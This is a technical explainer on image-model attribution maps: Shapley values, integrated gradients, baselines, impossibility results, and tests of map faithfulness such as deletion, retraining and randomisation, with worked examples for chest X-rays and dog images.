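RISE makes its masks by enlarging small random grids, blurring the edges and shifting them, because masking pixels independently can cause erratic changes in the output. In one photograph of several sheep, a ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

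Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. With $n$ regions in total, region $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \Big( v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S) \Big) ,$$

which is the average effect of revealing it over all the orders in which the regions could appear. This is the averaging that gave each of the two dogs ½ under the larger-value model, where a dog adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second.

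An exact calculation needs the class score for every set of visible regions, which is about $10^{59}$ sets for the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the exact problem as NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known. In practice, programs divide the image into fewer regions, sample some of the sets, or both.

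The table compares the three methods on the two-dog image, with an empty background as a third region that neither model uses. The RISE values are calculated assuming that each region is visible half the time, independently of the others.

| Method | Larger value: each dog | Larger value: background | Smaller value: each dog | Smaller value: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
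| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each method has a different limitation. Occlusion gives the dogs 0 under the larger-value model, just as it would if the model ignored dogs. RISE gives the background 0.75 because at least one dog is visible in three out of four masks, so only the differences between its attributions are meaningful. The Shapley values are the same for a model that needs at least one dog and a model that needs both, so they don't show whether hiding one dog would change the output.

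Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Suppose the inputs are the two evidence values, 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assign the larger-value model's whole output to the left dog, because the left value is larger along the entire line from the baseline. The Shapley values are 0.55 for the left dog and 0.45 for the right, because the right dog would add 0.9 if it came first. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with the smaller of two values and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

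### What completeness promises

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x') .$$

For Shapley values, the baseline output is the class score with every region hidden. Completeness means that attributions can be read in units of the class score. If the score rises from 0 to 1 and a region has an attribution of 0.5, the method attributes half of the rise to that region. Occlusion is not complete, since in the larger-value example its attributions add up to 0 although the two dogs together account for the entire output.

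Completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the right total, so a method that assigned the whole difference to the top-left pixel of every image would satisfy it. An attribution also needn't equal the effect of any particular change. Under the larger-value model, each dog's Shapley value is ½, but removing one dog leaves the score unchanged.

Researchers therefore add further requirements, or axioms. One is that an input with no effect on the function gets an attribution of 0. Another is linearity, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. More than one method satisfies these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that also treats interchangeable inputs equally, but note that averaging over several paths gives other methods that qualify, including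 Shapley values.

### The baseline changes the answer

In the one-pixel example, the pixel's attribution is 1 with a baseline of 0, 2 with a baseline of −1, and 0 with a baseline of 1, because the function is flat above 1. All three attributions satisfy completeness. An attribution is therefore always a comparison with a particular alternative, even if the heat map doesn't show it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the class score is close to 0, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score of the explained image. They suggest a black image for object recognition. But integrated gradients multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a completely black pixel then always gets 0, however much the model relies on it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so black is an awkward baseline for a model that should detect air around a collapsed lung.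 Another patient's X-ray would be a more natural baseline, but if it showed a drain in the same place, the drain in the explained image would get little or no attribution.

Methods that hide regions must also choose what to put in their place. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that pasting an oval piece of a picture onto a plain canvas may lead a classifier to detect a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp outline but leaves some of the original content, and a good classifier can often infer the rest from it.

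Replacing hidden regions with content from real images raises a further question, which affects Shapley values in particular. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it detects a drain and 0 otherwise, and ignores the lungs. A fifth of all patients have a drain, as do four fifths of those with a collapsed lung. The patient in the image has both. There are two common ways to fill in the hidden regions:

- The interventional version draws the replacement from all patients, whatever is still visible. The drain gets 0.8 and the lung gets 0.
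- The conditional version draws it from patients who match the visible part. Revealing the collapsed lung then raises the expected output from 0.2 to 0.8, because such patients usually have a drain. The drain gets 0.5 and the lung gets 0.3.

Both pairs add up to 0.8, the difference between this patient's output and the average. Only the first describes reliance, since changing the lung has no effect on this model. The second mixes in a correlation from the data and would partly reassure a clinician about the model. However, the interventional version combines parts of different patients into images that may resemble nothing in the training data.

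### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring a model's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) are. It also assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

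"Random guessing" here means choosing between two hypotheses about the model by tossing a coin. A coin toss is right half the time under either hypothesis, so its two success rates add up to 1. The theorem implies that no rule for choosing based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum for every model in the set.

Three one-pixel functions show why. All of them are 0 at the baseline $x'=0$ and 1 at the input $x=2$.

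| Function | Attribution at $x=2$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | none |
| $x/2$ | 1 | output rises |
| $2x$ up to $x=1$, then $3-x$ | 1 | output falls |

With only one input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the difference in output between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives 1 in all three cases. The functions behave differently near the input, but the attribution doesn't show this because their changes between the baseline and the input add up to the same total. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, since adding such a function of a single pixel to a model also adds the function's attribution to the model's.

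The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a rich set. It doesn't show that maps of trained networks are always uninformative, since training may produce better-behaved functions. Integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's axioms for the method, so the axioms don't contradict one another, although Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proving that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

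Plain gradients would distinguish the three functions, and the theorem does not apply to them because they are not complete. But they have a related problem, which *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) analyses for tabular data. The paper calls an explanation informative if the functions that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. Among all differentiable functions, gradients are not informative, because a function with a known slope at one point can bend arbitrarily just beyond it. They become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small. Another remedy is to show that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input. For image networks, this means that a map is more informative if there is separate evidence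 that the network responds smoothly to changes. Smoothness can't be assumed, because maps can be altered while the prediction stays the same, as *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* reports for CLIP-based models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what one wants to know about the model, then testing it directly by running the model repeatedly. They argue that this simple approach can outperform complicated attribution methods. For the two dogs, four runs are enough: both visible, each one alone, and neither. These runs show whether either dog is enough or the model needs both. An exact Shapley calculation uses the same four outputs but averages them, which loses this information.

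The edited images of Pérez-García and colleagues provided such a test for the X-ray model. Direct tests need realistic edits and a specific suspicion, which a map can help provide. If the map highlights a drain, a researcher can edit out the drain and check whether the class score falls. A map that doesn't highlight the drain is much weaker evidence that the model ignores it, because the collapsed lung may have been enough on its own to produce the score.

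## How can we test whether a map shows what the model relied on?

If a map highlights a chest drain, researchers can test whether that one model relies on that one cue. Someone choosing between mapping methods needs more general evidence that a method's maps tend to highlight what models rely on, but a trained network doesn't come with a correct map to compare against. Researchers deal with this in three ways. They remove the regions that a map ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, scramble the model and check whether the map changes too, or plant evidence so that they know the correct map in advance.

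### Deletion and insertion

The standard removal tests come from the paper that introduced RISE. In the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues rank the pixels by attribution, set the highest-ranked batch to zero and record the model's probability for the class. They repeat this until the image is blank, plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve. A small area means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

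Suppose an X-ray consists of four equal regions: a drain, the edge of a collapsed lung, the heart and an empty corner. The model's output is 0.8 for a visible drain plus 0.1 for a visible lung edge. The table shows the deletion curves for two maps.

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, lung edge, heart, corner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
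| Lung edge, drain, heart, corner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the first area as

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) \approx 0.14 .$$

Insertion, starting here from an empty image, gives an area of 0.76 for the map that ranks the drain first and 0.59 for the map that ranks the lung first. The faithful map, which ranks the drain first, scores better on both tests, although a clinician would prefer the other. The main attraction of removal tests is that they need no human opinion about where the evidence should be.

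For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion areas of 0.108 for RISE, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion with a sliding square. The insertion areas, in the same order, are 0.727, 0.677 and 0.662. RISE works much like the deletion test, so the comparison may favour it.

### Unfamiliar images

A half-erased photograph looks unlike the training images, so if the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strange appearance of what is left. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images,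 but the original network could not use it in that form.

The high figure is plausible because a tenth of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image is still about 5,000, as many as in a full 71 × 71 image. A random selection also spreads those pixels over the whole scene.

The replacement colour also affects the results. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant value for deletion because "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But a patch can fool a classifier without hiding any evidence. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of mapping methods under deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, adds that the size of the pieces removed also matters, as does whether one tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one.

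In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) favour using the same baseline for the test as for the map. But the test then has the same blind spot as the map. With a black baseline, neither integrated gradients nor a deletion test can show that the model relies on a black pixel.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose to remove the unfamiliarity by training on it. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

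1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in the map's favour.

They did this for 18 variants of mapping methods on three image collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back) all did worse than a random ranking, meaning that a new network learned more from images without their supposedly most important pixels than from images without randomly chosen ones. The two methods that did much better than random were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which compute gradients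 for 15 noisy copies of an image and then average their squares or take their variance.

The result alarmed many users of these maps, but ROAR doesn't measure reliance, because the network it scores is not the one the map explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Their demonstration on artificial data shows how much the two networks can differ. They generated 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and ranked them in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell soon after they began removing the 12 useless features, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking.

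However, all 16 features in their data share a source of noise, so a linear model can use the "useless" ones to estimate the noise and subtract it. In the simplest version, $x_1$ is the label plus noise, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. Changing $x_2$ changes the output, so the model relies on $x_2$, and the deletion test without retraining correctly detects this. ROAR instead detects which features contain information about the label that a new model can't get elsewhere.

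It can also miss that information if the mask reveals the class. Suppose a map always ranks the left half highest in dog pictures and the right half highest in cat pictures. Replacing those halves with grey lets a new network reach perfect accuracy from the position of the grey area alone. With real maps the clue would be subtler, such as a bird-shaped hole. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) listed the positions of missing pixels as an additional cue for the retrained model.

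Cai and colleagues identify another way for evidence to remain in an image after ROAR removes parts of it. Suppose a patch of feathers raises a network's score for "kite" by 1 and its score for "eagle" by 2. If both scores start at 0 and there are no other classes, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 27%. The patch correctly gets a negative attribution for "kite", so ROAR removes it last. But the patch still shows part of a bird, and a new network can learn to recognise kites from it.

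Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest, and measure how well a network can classify from what remains. To stay closer to the original model, they freeze its backbone and retrain only the head, on a tenth of the training images. They also run the opposite test, removing pixels with large attributions of either sign, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. If the map is useful, accuracy should stay high in the first test and be low in the second.

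On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 for a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows. A version averaged over noisy copies of the image scored about 30 for both. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight path from the baseline. For example, $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ is 0 everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so both inputs get an attribution of 0, although changing either input alone would change the output.

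The mask can still reveal the class when pixels are kept instead of removed. If a map kept one corner of every dog picture and the opposite corner of every cat picture, a retrained network could classify perfectly. Freezing the backbone limits this but can't rule it out. Cai and colleagues also count it in the test's favour that integrated gradients perform best in their small experiments, as theory had led them to expect. But the test is meant to check that theory, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the test works.

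### Better fillings, missing tokens and adversarial pixels

Another fix is to make the altered images less strange. ROAD (remove and debias), from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, which also makes the outline of the mask harder to detect. The paper compares the rankings of eight mapping methods with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, so retraining changed the rankings little when pixels were filled this way.

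Agreement between two versions of a test doesn't show that either is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD give blurry maps better scores. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model, so any improvement in its score must come from something else. This probably happens because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a map marks scattered pixels for removal, the pixels left between them still show what was there, while a smooth map marks the whole area. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others appeared to remove scattered pixels, so blurriness may explain part of that success.

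Vision transformers allow a different kind of removal. Because they process a list of tokens of any length, a researcher can delete a patch's token before the first layer and put nothing in its place. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the name "missingness bias" to errors that arise when a model reacts to the replacement for a feature instead of its absence. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, report from that work that dropping tokens represents absence better than grey patches do. They use this to compute

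$$\Delta_k = f(\text{all 196 tokens}) - f(\text{all but token } k)$$

for each patch.

Dropping tokens avoids having to choose a colour, but the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the network can use the shape of the gap. If a model was trained only on complete sets of tokens, its output may also change simply because tokens are missing, particularly when many are. And $\Delta_k$ is a form of occlusion, so two patches that are each enough for the label can both get 0.

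*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) tests a map by slightly altering the places it ranks highest instead of erasing them. It computes an altered copy of the whole input, using the model's gradients to choose the changes that most increase the model's error, and then copies the altered values into those places only. The paper compares this procedure with setting values to zero and with filling them in from neighbours, on images, sound and recordings of brain activity. On each of six kinds of input, the mapping method that this procedure ranked first differed from the first choice of both alternatives, which agreed with each other on four. For images, it ranked a variant of Grad-CAM first, while both alternatives ranked ordinary Grad-CAM first.

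To decide which procedure to trust, Hsieh and colleagues examine random maps, for which removing the "most" and "least" important features should have the same effect. They report that their procedure usually comes closest to this. The check is weaker than it looks, because the top and bottom tenths of a random ranking are both random, so the expected difference is zero even if whatever replaces the removed features is misleading. A departure from zero must come from using too few random maps or from other details of the calculation, such as dividing by a small total effect.

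Hsieh and colleagues also compared the rankings obtained by removing the most and the least important features first. The two rankings agreed best under their procedure in 30 of 48 settings, but in only five of nine for images, against four for filling in from neighbours. They note that consistent rankings can still be biased. Their changes are also tiny and designed to mislead the model, so they show where it is easily disturbed, which may not match what happens when the drain disappears from an X-ray.

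### Scrambling the model

Randomisation tests do not alter the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the pixels, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

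Some methods produced maps that barely changed. The best-known case was guided backpropagation, whose maps still showed crisp outlines of the object after the upper layers were randomized. Kang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that maps of untrained networks can look plausible. An edge detector would likewise outline a drain on an X-ray whether or not the model had learned to use drains, and a person who expected the model to rely on them might take the outline as confirmation.

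Later critics accepted the requirement but disputed what the comparison measures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the results, because the images themselves can make maps similar. For example, a model might compute $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for a picture with one white pixel, $x_1=1$, and one black pixel, $x_2=0$. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives attributions of $w_1$ and 0. Randomizing the weights changes the first attribution but leaves the second at 0. Heat maps commonly drop the sign and scale the largest value to 1, which makes the two maps identical, even though each is correct for its own model if black is the baseline. Handwritten digits on a black background produce the same effect on a larger scale.

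Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that randomising the upper layers leaves the features below them intact. If one feature has the value 10 and another 0.1, the first will almost always contribute more under random weights of similar size. A faithful map of the randomised network should therefore still partly resemble the original map. They also show that a method can score well without explaining anything, for example by drawing new noise for every model, which changes its maps completely.

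Ranking methods by how much their maps change is therefore a mistake. The test is still useful as a minimum requirement when it is clear how the maps should change. If two models demonstrably rely on different regions of the same image but a method gives both the same map, at least one of those maps is wrong.

### Planting the evidence

Unlike removal and randomisation, planting a cue in the image provides a known right answer to check the map against. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen image tests of this kind, which differ mainly in how they make sure the model uses the planted cue.

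Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify ordinary photographs, for example with a watermark, a blur, a change of brightness or a shift in colour. They arrange the data so that a classifier can reach high accuracy only by relying on the modification. Suppose a coin toss decides each photograph's label, and one of the two labels comes with a watermark. Nothing else in the picture predicts the label, so a classifier without access to the watermark would be right half the time on new images. One that scores 95% must be using it. The researchers then calculate

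$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\text{attribution inside the modified region}}{\text{attribution in the whole image}} .$$

The result needs a comparison with the region's size. If the watermark covers 5% of the picture, a completely uniform map already scores 5%.

High accuracy proves that the classifier uses the watermark, but it may need only part of it, such as one letter. A faithful map would then leave the rest of the watermark dark. Pictures without a watermark are also a problem, because the classifier gives them the other label when it detects no watermark anywhere in the picture, so no single region accounts for the label.

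For their grid test in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao and colleagues (2022) arrange unmodified photographs of different classes in a grid, compute the map for one class and check how much of it falls on that class's picture. Earlier tests had used such grids with ordinary networks, but their results are hard to interpret. A network with large receptive fields may use a road in one cell as evidence for a car in another, and a map that correctly shows this gets a lower score. Rao and colleagues therefore modify the network so that pictures of other classes cannot influence its output for the class being tested. Any attribution outside the right cell is then certainly an error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues applied the same logic when they cut a network's connections to the bottom of the image. The test cannot confirm that attribution inside the right cell is correct,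 because the network's evidence could be anywhere in that cell.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse and colleagues, 2023) makes fewer assumptions about what the model ought to use. Its images are computer-generated birds whose classes differ in their combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To measure how important the beak is to a model, it generates the same bird without a beak and records the change in output. The correct answer therefore comes from the tested model's own response, and removing the part leaves no grey rectangle in the image. *FunnyBirds* also checks whether a map highlights parts that are sufficient for the class and whether it wrongly highlights irrelevant ones. However, it tests models only on cartoon birds, and removing one part at a time can make either of two redundant parts look unimportant.

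The sixteen tests included 121 uses of methods that explain an existing model and only five of models with built-in explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected this imbalance because they consider models with built-in explanations transparent by definition and see no need to test them further. But testing can still be useful, because a built-in score for an image patch can be an exact part of the calculation and also depend on content elsewhere in the image, which a grid test could reveal.

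### Shortcuts the examiner doesn't know about

In all these tests, the examiner knows which region to check, but an auditor of a real model often doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on a planted artefact and compared them with models that did not. They then assessed whether explanations would reveal the difference to someone who hadn't been told what to look for.

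The explanations they tested were largely ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also seemed to show a shortcut in models that had none. A map can fail this test even if it would do well on Attr%. If the cue is a slight blur across the whole background, a faithful map highlights the background but doesn't show which property of it matters, so the viewer has to work out whether it is the sharpness, the colour or the kind of room.

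### Why human-drawn boxes measure plausibility

Many evaluations use boxes or outlines drawn by people instead of planted evidence. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight image collections with such annotations and reports alignment and faithfulness separately. The alignment scores come from the Pointing Game and the overlap between the map and the annotation, while the faithfulness score comes from the insertion test.

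The separation is necessary because an annotation describes the picture, not the model. In their pet photographs, for instance, the animal's outline stands in for a human explanation of its breed, and that outline is the same for two classifiers that rely on completely different regions. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a picture "car" because of the road. If maps are scored against the car's outline, highlighting the road counts as a miss and highlighting the car counts as a hit, even though the model relied on the road.

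The scores also depend on the photographs. With one network design, RISE hit the annotated object in 87% of cases on PASCAL VOC and 51% on MSCOCO. Smaller objects could produce such a difference even if the maps were equally faithful.

Once an intervention has established what a model relies on, boxes are useful for judging the model's behaviour rather than the map's accuracy. Kang and colleagues divide the largest token score $\Delta_k$ outside the object's box by the largest inside it, so a ratio above 1 means that the single most influential patch lies outside. Evidence outside the box may still be legitimate context.

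### The tests disagree with one another

These tests often favour different methods, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly, and a method ranked at the top by one measure was often at the bottom by another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find similar disagreement among tests with planted evidence. Different methods perform best in different studies, and few of the studies compared their results with earlier ones.

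Some of this disagreement is noise, but some is unavoidable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two criteria rank the same explanations in opposite order. Two of its criteria are sufficiency, the drop in the model's output when only the highlighted region remains (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, the drop when that region is removed (higher is better).

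Extending the two-dog image produces such a reversal. If a model adds 0.6 to its score when at least one dog is visible and 0.4 when a leash is visible, the complete picture scores 1.

| Highlighted region | Output with only this region | Loss (sufficiency) | Output without this region | Loss (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Leash | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

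The left dog is the better explanation by sufficiency, while the leash is better by comprehensiveness. Better image editing would not remove this conflict, because it comes from how the model actually responds. Sarpong and Commey advise using several measures and reporting where they differ, which helps only if the reader knows what each one tests.

### When the question gives away the answer

Vision-language models also use text as evidence. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) shows how this can make removal tests misleading. If a model can answer from the question alone, its confidence stays at 1 when the right part of the image is deleted, so even an ideal map gets the worst possible score on the deletion test. On the insertion test, every map gets a perfect score, including a random one, because the model's confidence is already 1 when the image is empty.

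They compared eight mapping methods and a random baseline on three VLMs. The methods' ranking when parts of the image were removed was almost uncorrelated with their ranking when words were removed (rank correlation −0.06). This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a method could also be good at scoring patches and bad at scoring words.

Their alternative measures how much patches and words achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. Let $I$ be the image, $T$ the text, and $I_k$ and $T_k$ the highest-ranked fraction $k$ of each. For deletion they calculate

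$$s(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T) ,$$

where $\setminus$ means "without". They form the same combination for insertion, starting from an empty image and empty text, and average both over all values of $k$. If patches and words contribute independently, so that their effects simply add up, the result is 0.

Suppose one model's confidence is 1 only when a particular patch and a particular word are both present, and another's is 1 when either is present. Otherwise, confidence is 0.

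| Model | Map that ranks both first | Map that ranks both last |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the patch and the word | 1 | 0 |
| Needs only one of them | −1 | 0 |

The measure rewards the right map when the model needs both the image and the text, but when the model can do without the image, the right map scores below the worst one, so a form of the original problem remains. Ky and colleagues reduce it by using datasets designed to make guessing from text difficult. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model used the image and text together, but a low score may mean either that the map is bad or that the model didn't need the image.

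The differences are small. The best method, an adaptation of layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, averaged 0.102, compared with 0.073 for random maps. Two methods designed for VLMs averaged 0.081. The researchers suspect that these two act largely as object detectors, highlighting what a person expects to see. They also report a rank correlation of 0.92, on 200 examples, between their measure and a standard measure of interaction from game theory. For that comparison, they treated the same top-ranked patches as one unit and the same top-ranked words as another, so the correlation supports the shortcut in their calculation more than the choice of interaction as a test of faithfulness.

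### What a pass establishes

The table assumes that the researchers carried out each test correctly and that the method under test did clearly better than a random map.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replacing the top-ranked regions lowers the output quickly | Whether missing evidence or an unfamiliar image caused the fall |
| Insertion | The top-ranked regions soon become sufficient against the chosen background | Whether they are necessary, and whether other regions would do as well |
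| Removal and retraining (ROAR) | The removed pixels held information that a new network could not recover | Whether the original model relied on it |
| Keeping pixels and retraining the head | The remaining pixels and their positions are enough to classify the image | Whether the content or the shape of the mask revealed the class |
| Removal with better infilling (ROAD) | The output falls even without conspicuous patches | How far the map's smoothness helped |
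| Dropping transformer tokens | The output depends on these patches, whatever colour one might have put there | Redundant patches, and reactions to an incomplete set of tokens |
| Randomised weights | The map depends on what the model has learned | Whether it shows this correctly |
| Planted cue (Zhou and colleagues) | The method can locate this kind of cue in this model | Other cues, and cues without a location |
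| Grid with separated classes (Rao and colleagues) | The method gives little credit to pictures that cannot affect the score | Which part of the right picture matters |
| Generated birds (*FunnyBirds*) | The map agrees with the measured effects of removing parts | Redundant parts, and natural photographs |
| Unknown shortcut (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues) | Explanations separate models with and without the shortcut, without a hint | Other types of shortcut |
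| Human-drawn boxes | The map is plausible | Whether it is faithful |
| Interaction of image and text | The top-ranked patches and words have a joint effect beyond their separate ones | Evidence that the image and the text both supply |

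## Do attention weights show what a model relied on?

An attention map shows the weights that one token in a transformer, often the class token, gives to the image patches. A single run of the model produces all the weights, whereas RISE needs thousands of masked copies of the image. But each weight describes only one step inside the network, so the map is less of a ready-made explanation than it looks.

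### From weight to contribution

An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, compare the query to a question, the key to a measure of a token's relevance to that question, and the value to the information that the token passes on. The weight with which token $i$ reads from token $j$ is

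$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The formula doesn't contain the values, so a token with a high weight can still add almost nothing to the weighted sum.

Suppose the class token of a chest X-ray model reads from only two patches, and each value is a single number.

| Patch | Weight | Value | Contribution |
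|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Drain | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

An attention map would show the background nine times as bright as the drain, although the drain supplies 92% of the mixture.

A token's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it, because the weights have to sum to 1. If a researcher drops the background token, the drain's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and the mixture from 1.09 to 10. The background token adds very little to the mixture, but its key reduces the drain's weight. How much this matters in a real model depends on which tokens take over the freed weight.

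### Following attention through the layers

Attention weights can also mislead because earlier layers mix information between tokens. Suppose that in the first of two layers, the right-hand patch's token reads from the left-hand patch with weight 0.8 and from itself with weight 0.2. In the second layer, the class token reads only from the right-hand token. The second layer's attention map then highlights only the right-hand patch, even if the decisive information came from the left.

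Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for text models in 2020, tries to trace information back to the input by multiplying the weights of successive layers. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, a common version computes

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big) .$$

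The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. In the example, the right-hand token after the first layer is 0.4 left-hand patch and 0.6 right-hand patch. The class token then takes half of its content from the right-hand token, so rollout gives the left-hand patch 0.2 and the right-hand patch 0.3. The remaining 0.5 is the class token's own earlier content, assuming that it read only from itself in the first layer.

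Rollout recovers the path from the left-hand patch, but it still uses only weights, so the patch's score would be the same even if its value in the first layer were zero. The map is also identical for every class, because the calculation stops before the output. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, add that averaging the heads can blur important patterns. Their method follows each head separately through the layers and keeps only the scores well above that head's average.

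Gradient-weighted methods multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, then combine the layers. In the two-patch example, if the class score is the mixture, the derivative for each weight is the patch's value, so the products are 0.09 and 1, the same as the contributions in the table. In a deep network, the derivative also reflects what later layers do with the information. Like other gradients, however, it can be close to zero when the model has more evidence than it needs. It also treats each weight as if it could change alone, although raising one weight always lowers others.

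Ayyar and colleagues compared rollout with a version that weights attention by gradients, using a vision transformer that classified photographs of Mexican buildings by architectural style. The area under the deletion curve, where smaller is better, fell from 0.345 with rollout to 0.296 with the gradient-weighted version. The gain is modest, since the areas had a standard deviation of more than 0.15.

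### A dispute that began with text

The debate over whether attention explains anything began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the existence of alternative weights doesn't show that the original ones explain nothing. Ayyar and colleagues also cite that paper for the view that plausibility matters alongside faithfulness. But for an overseer, a plausible map that isn't faithful is worse than no map, because it gives false reassurance.

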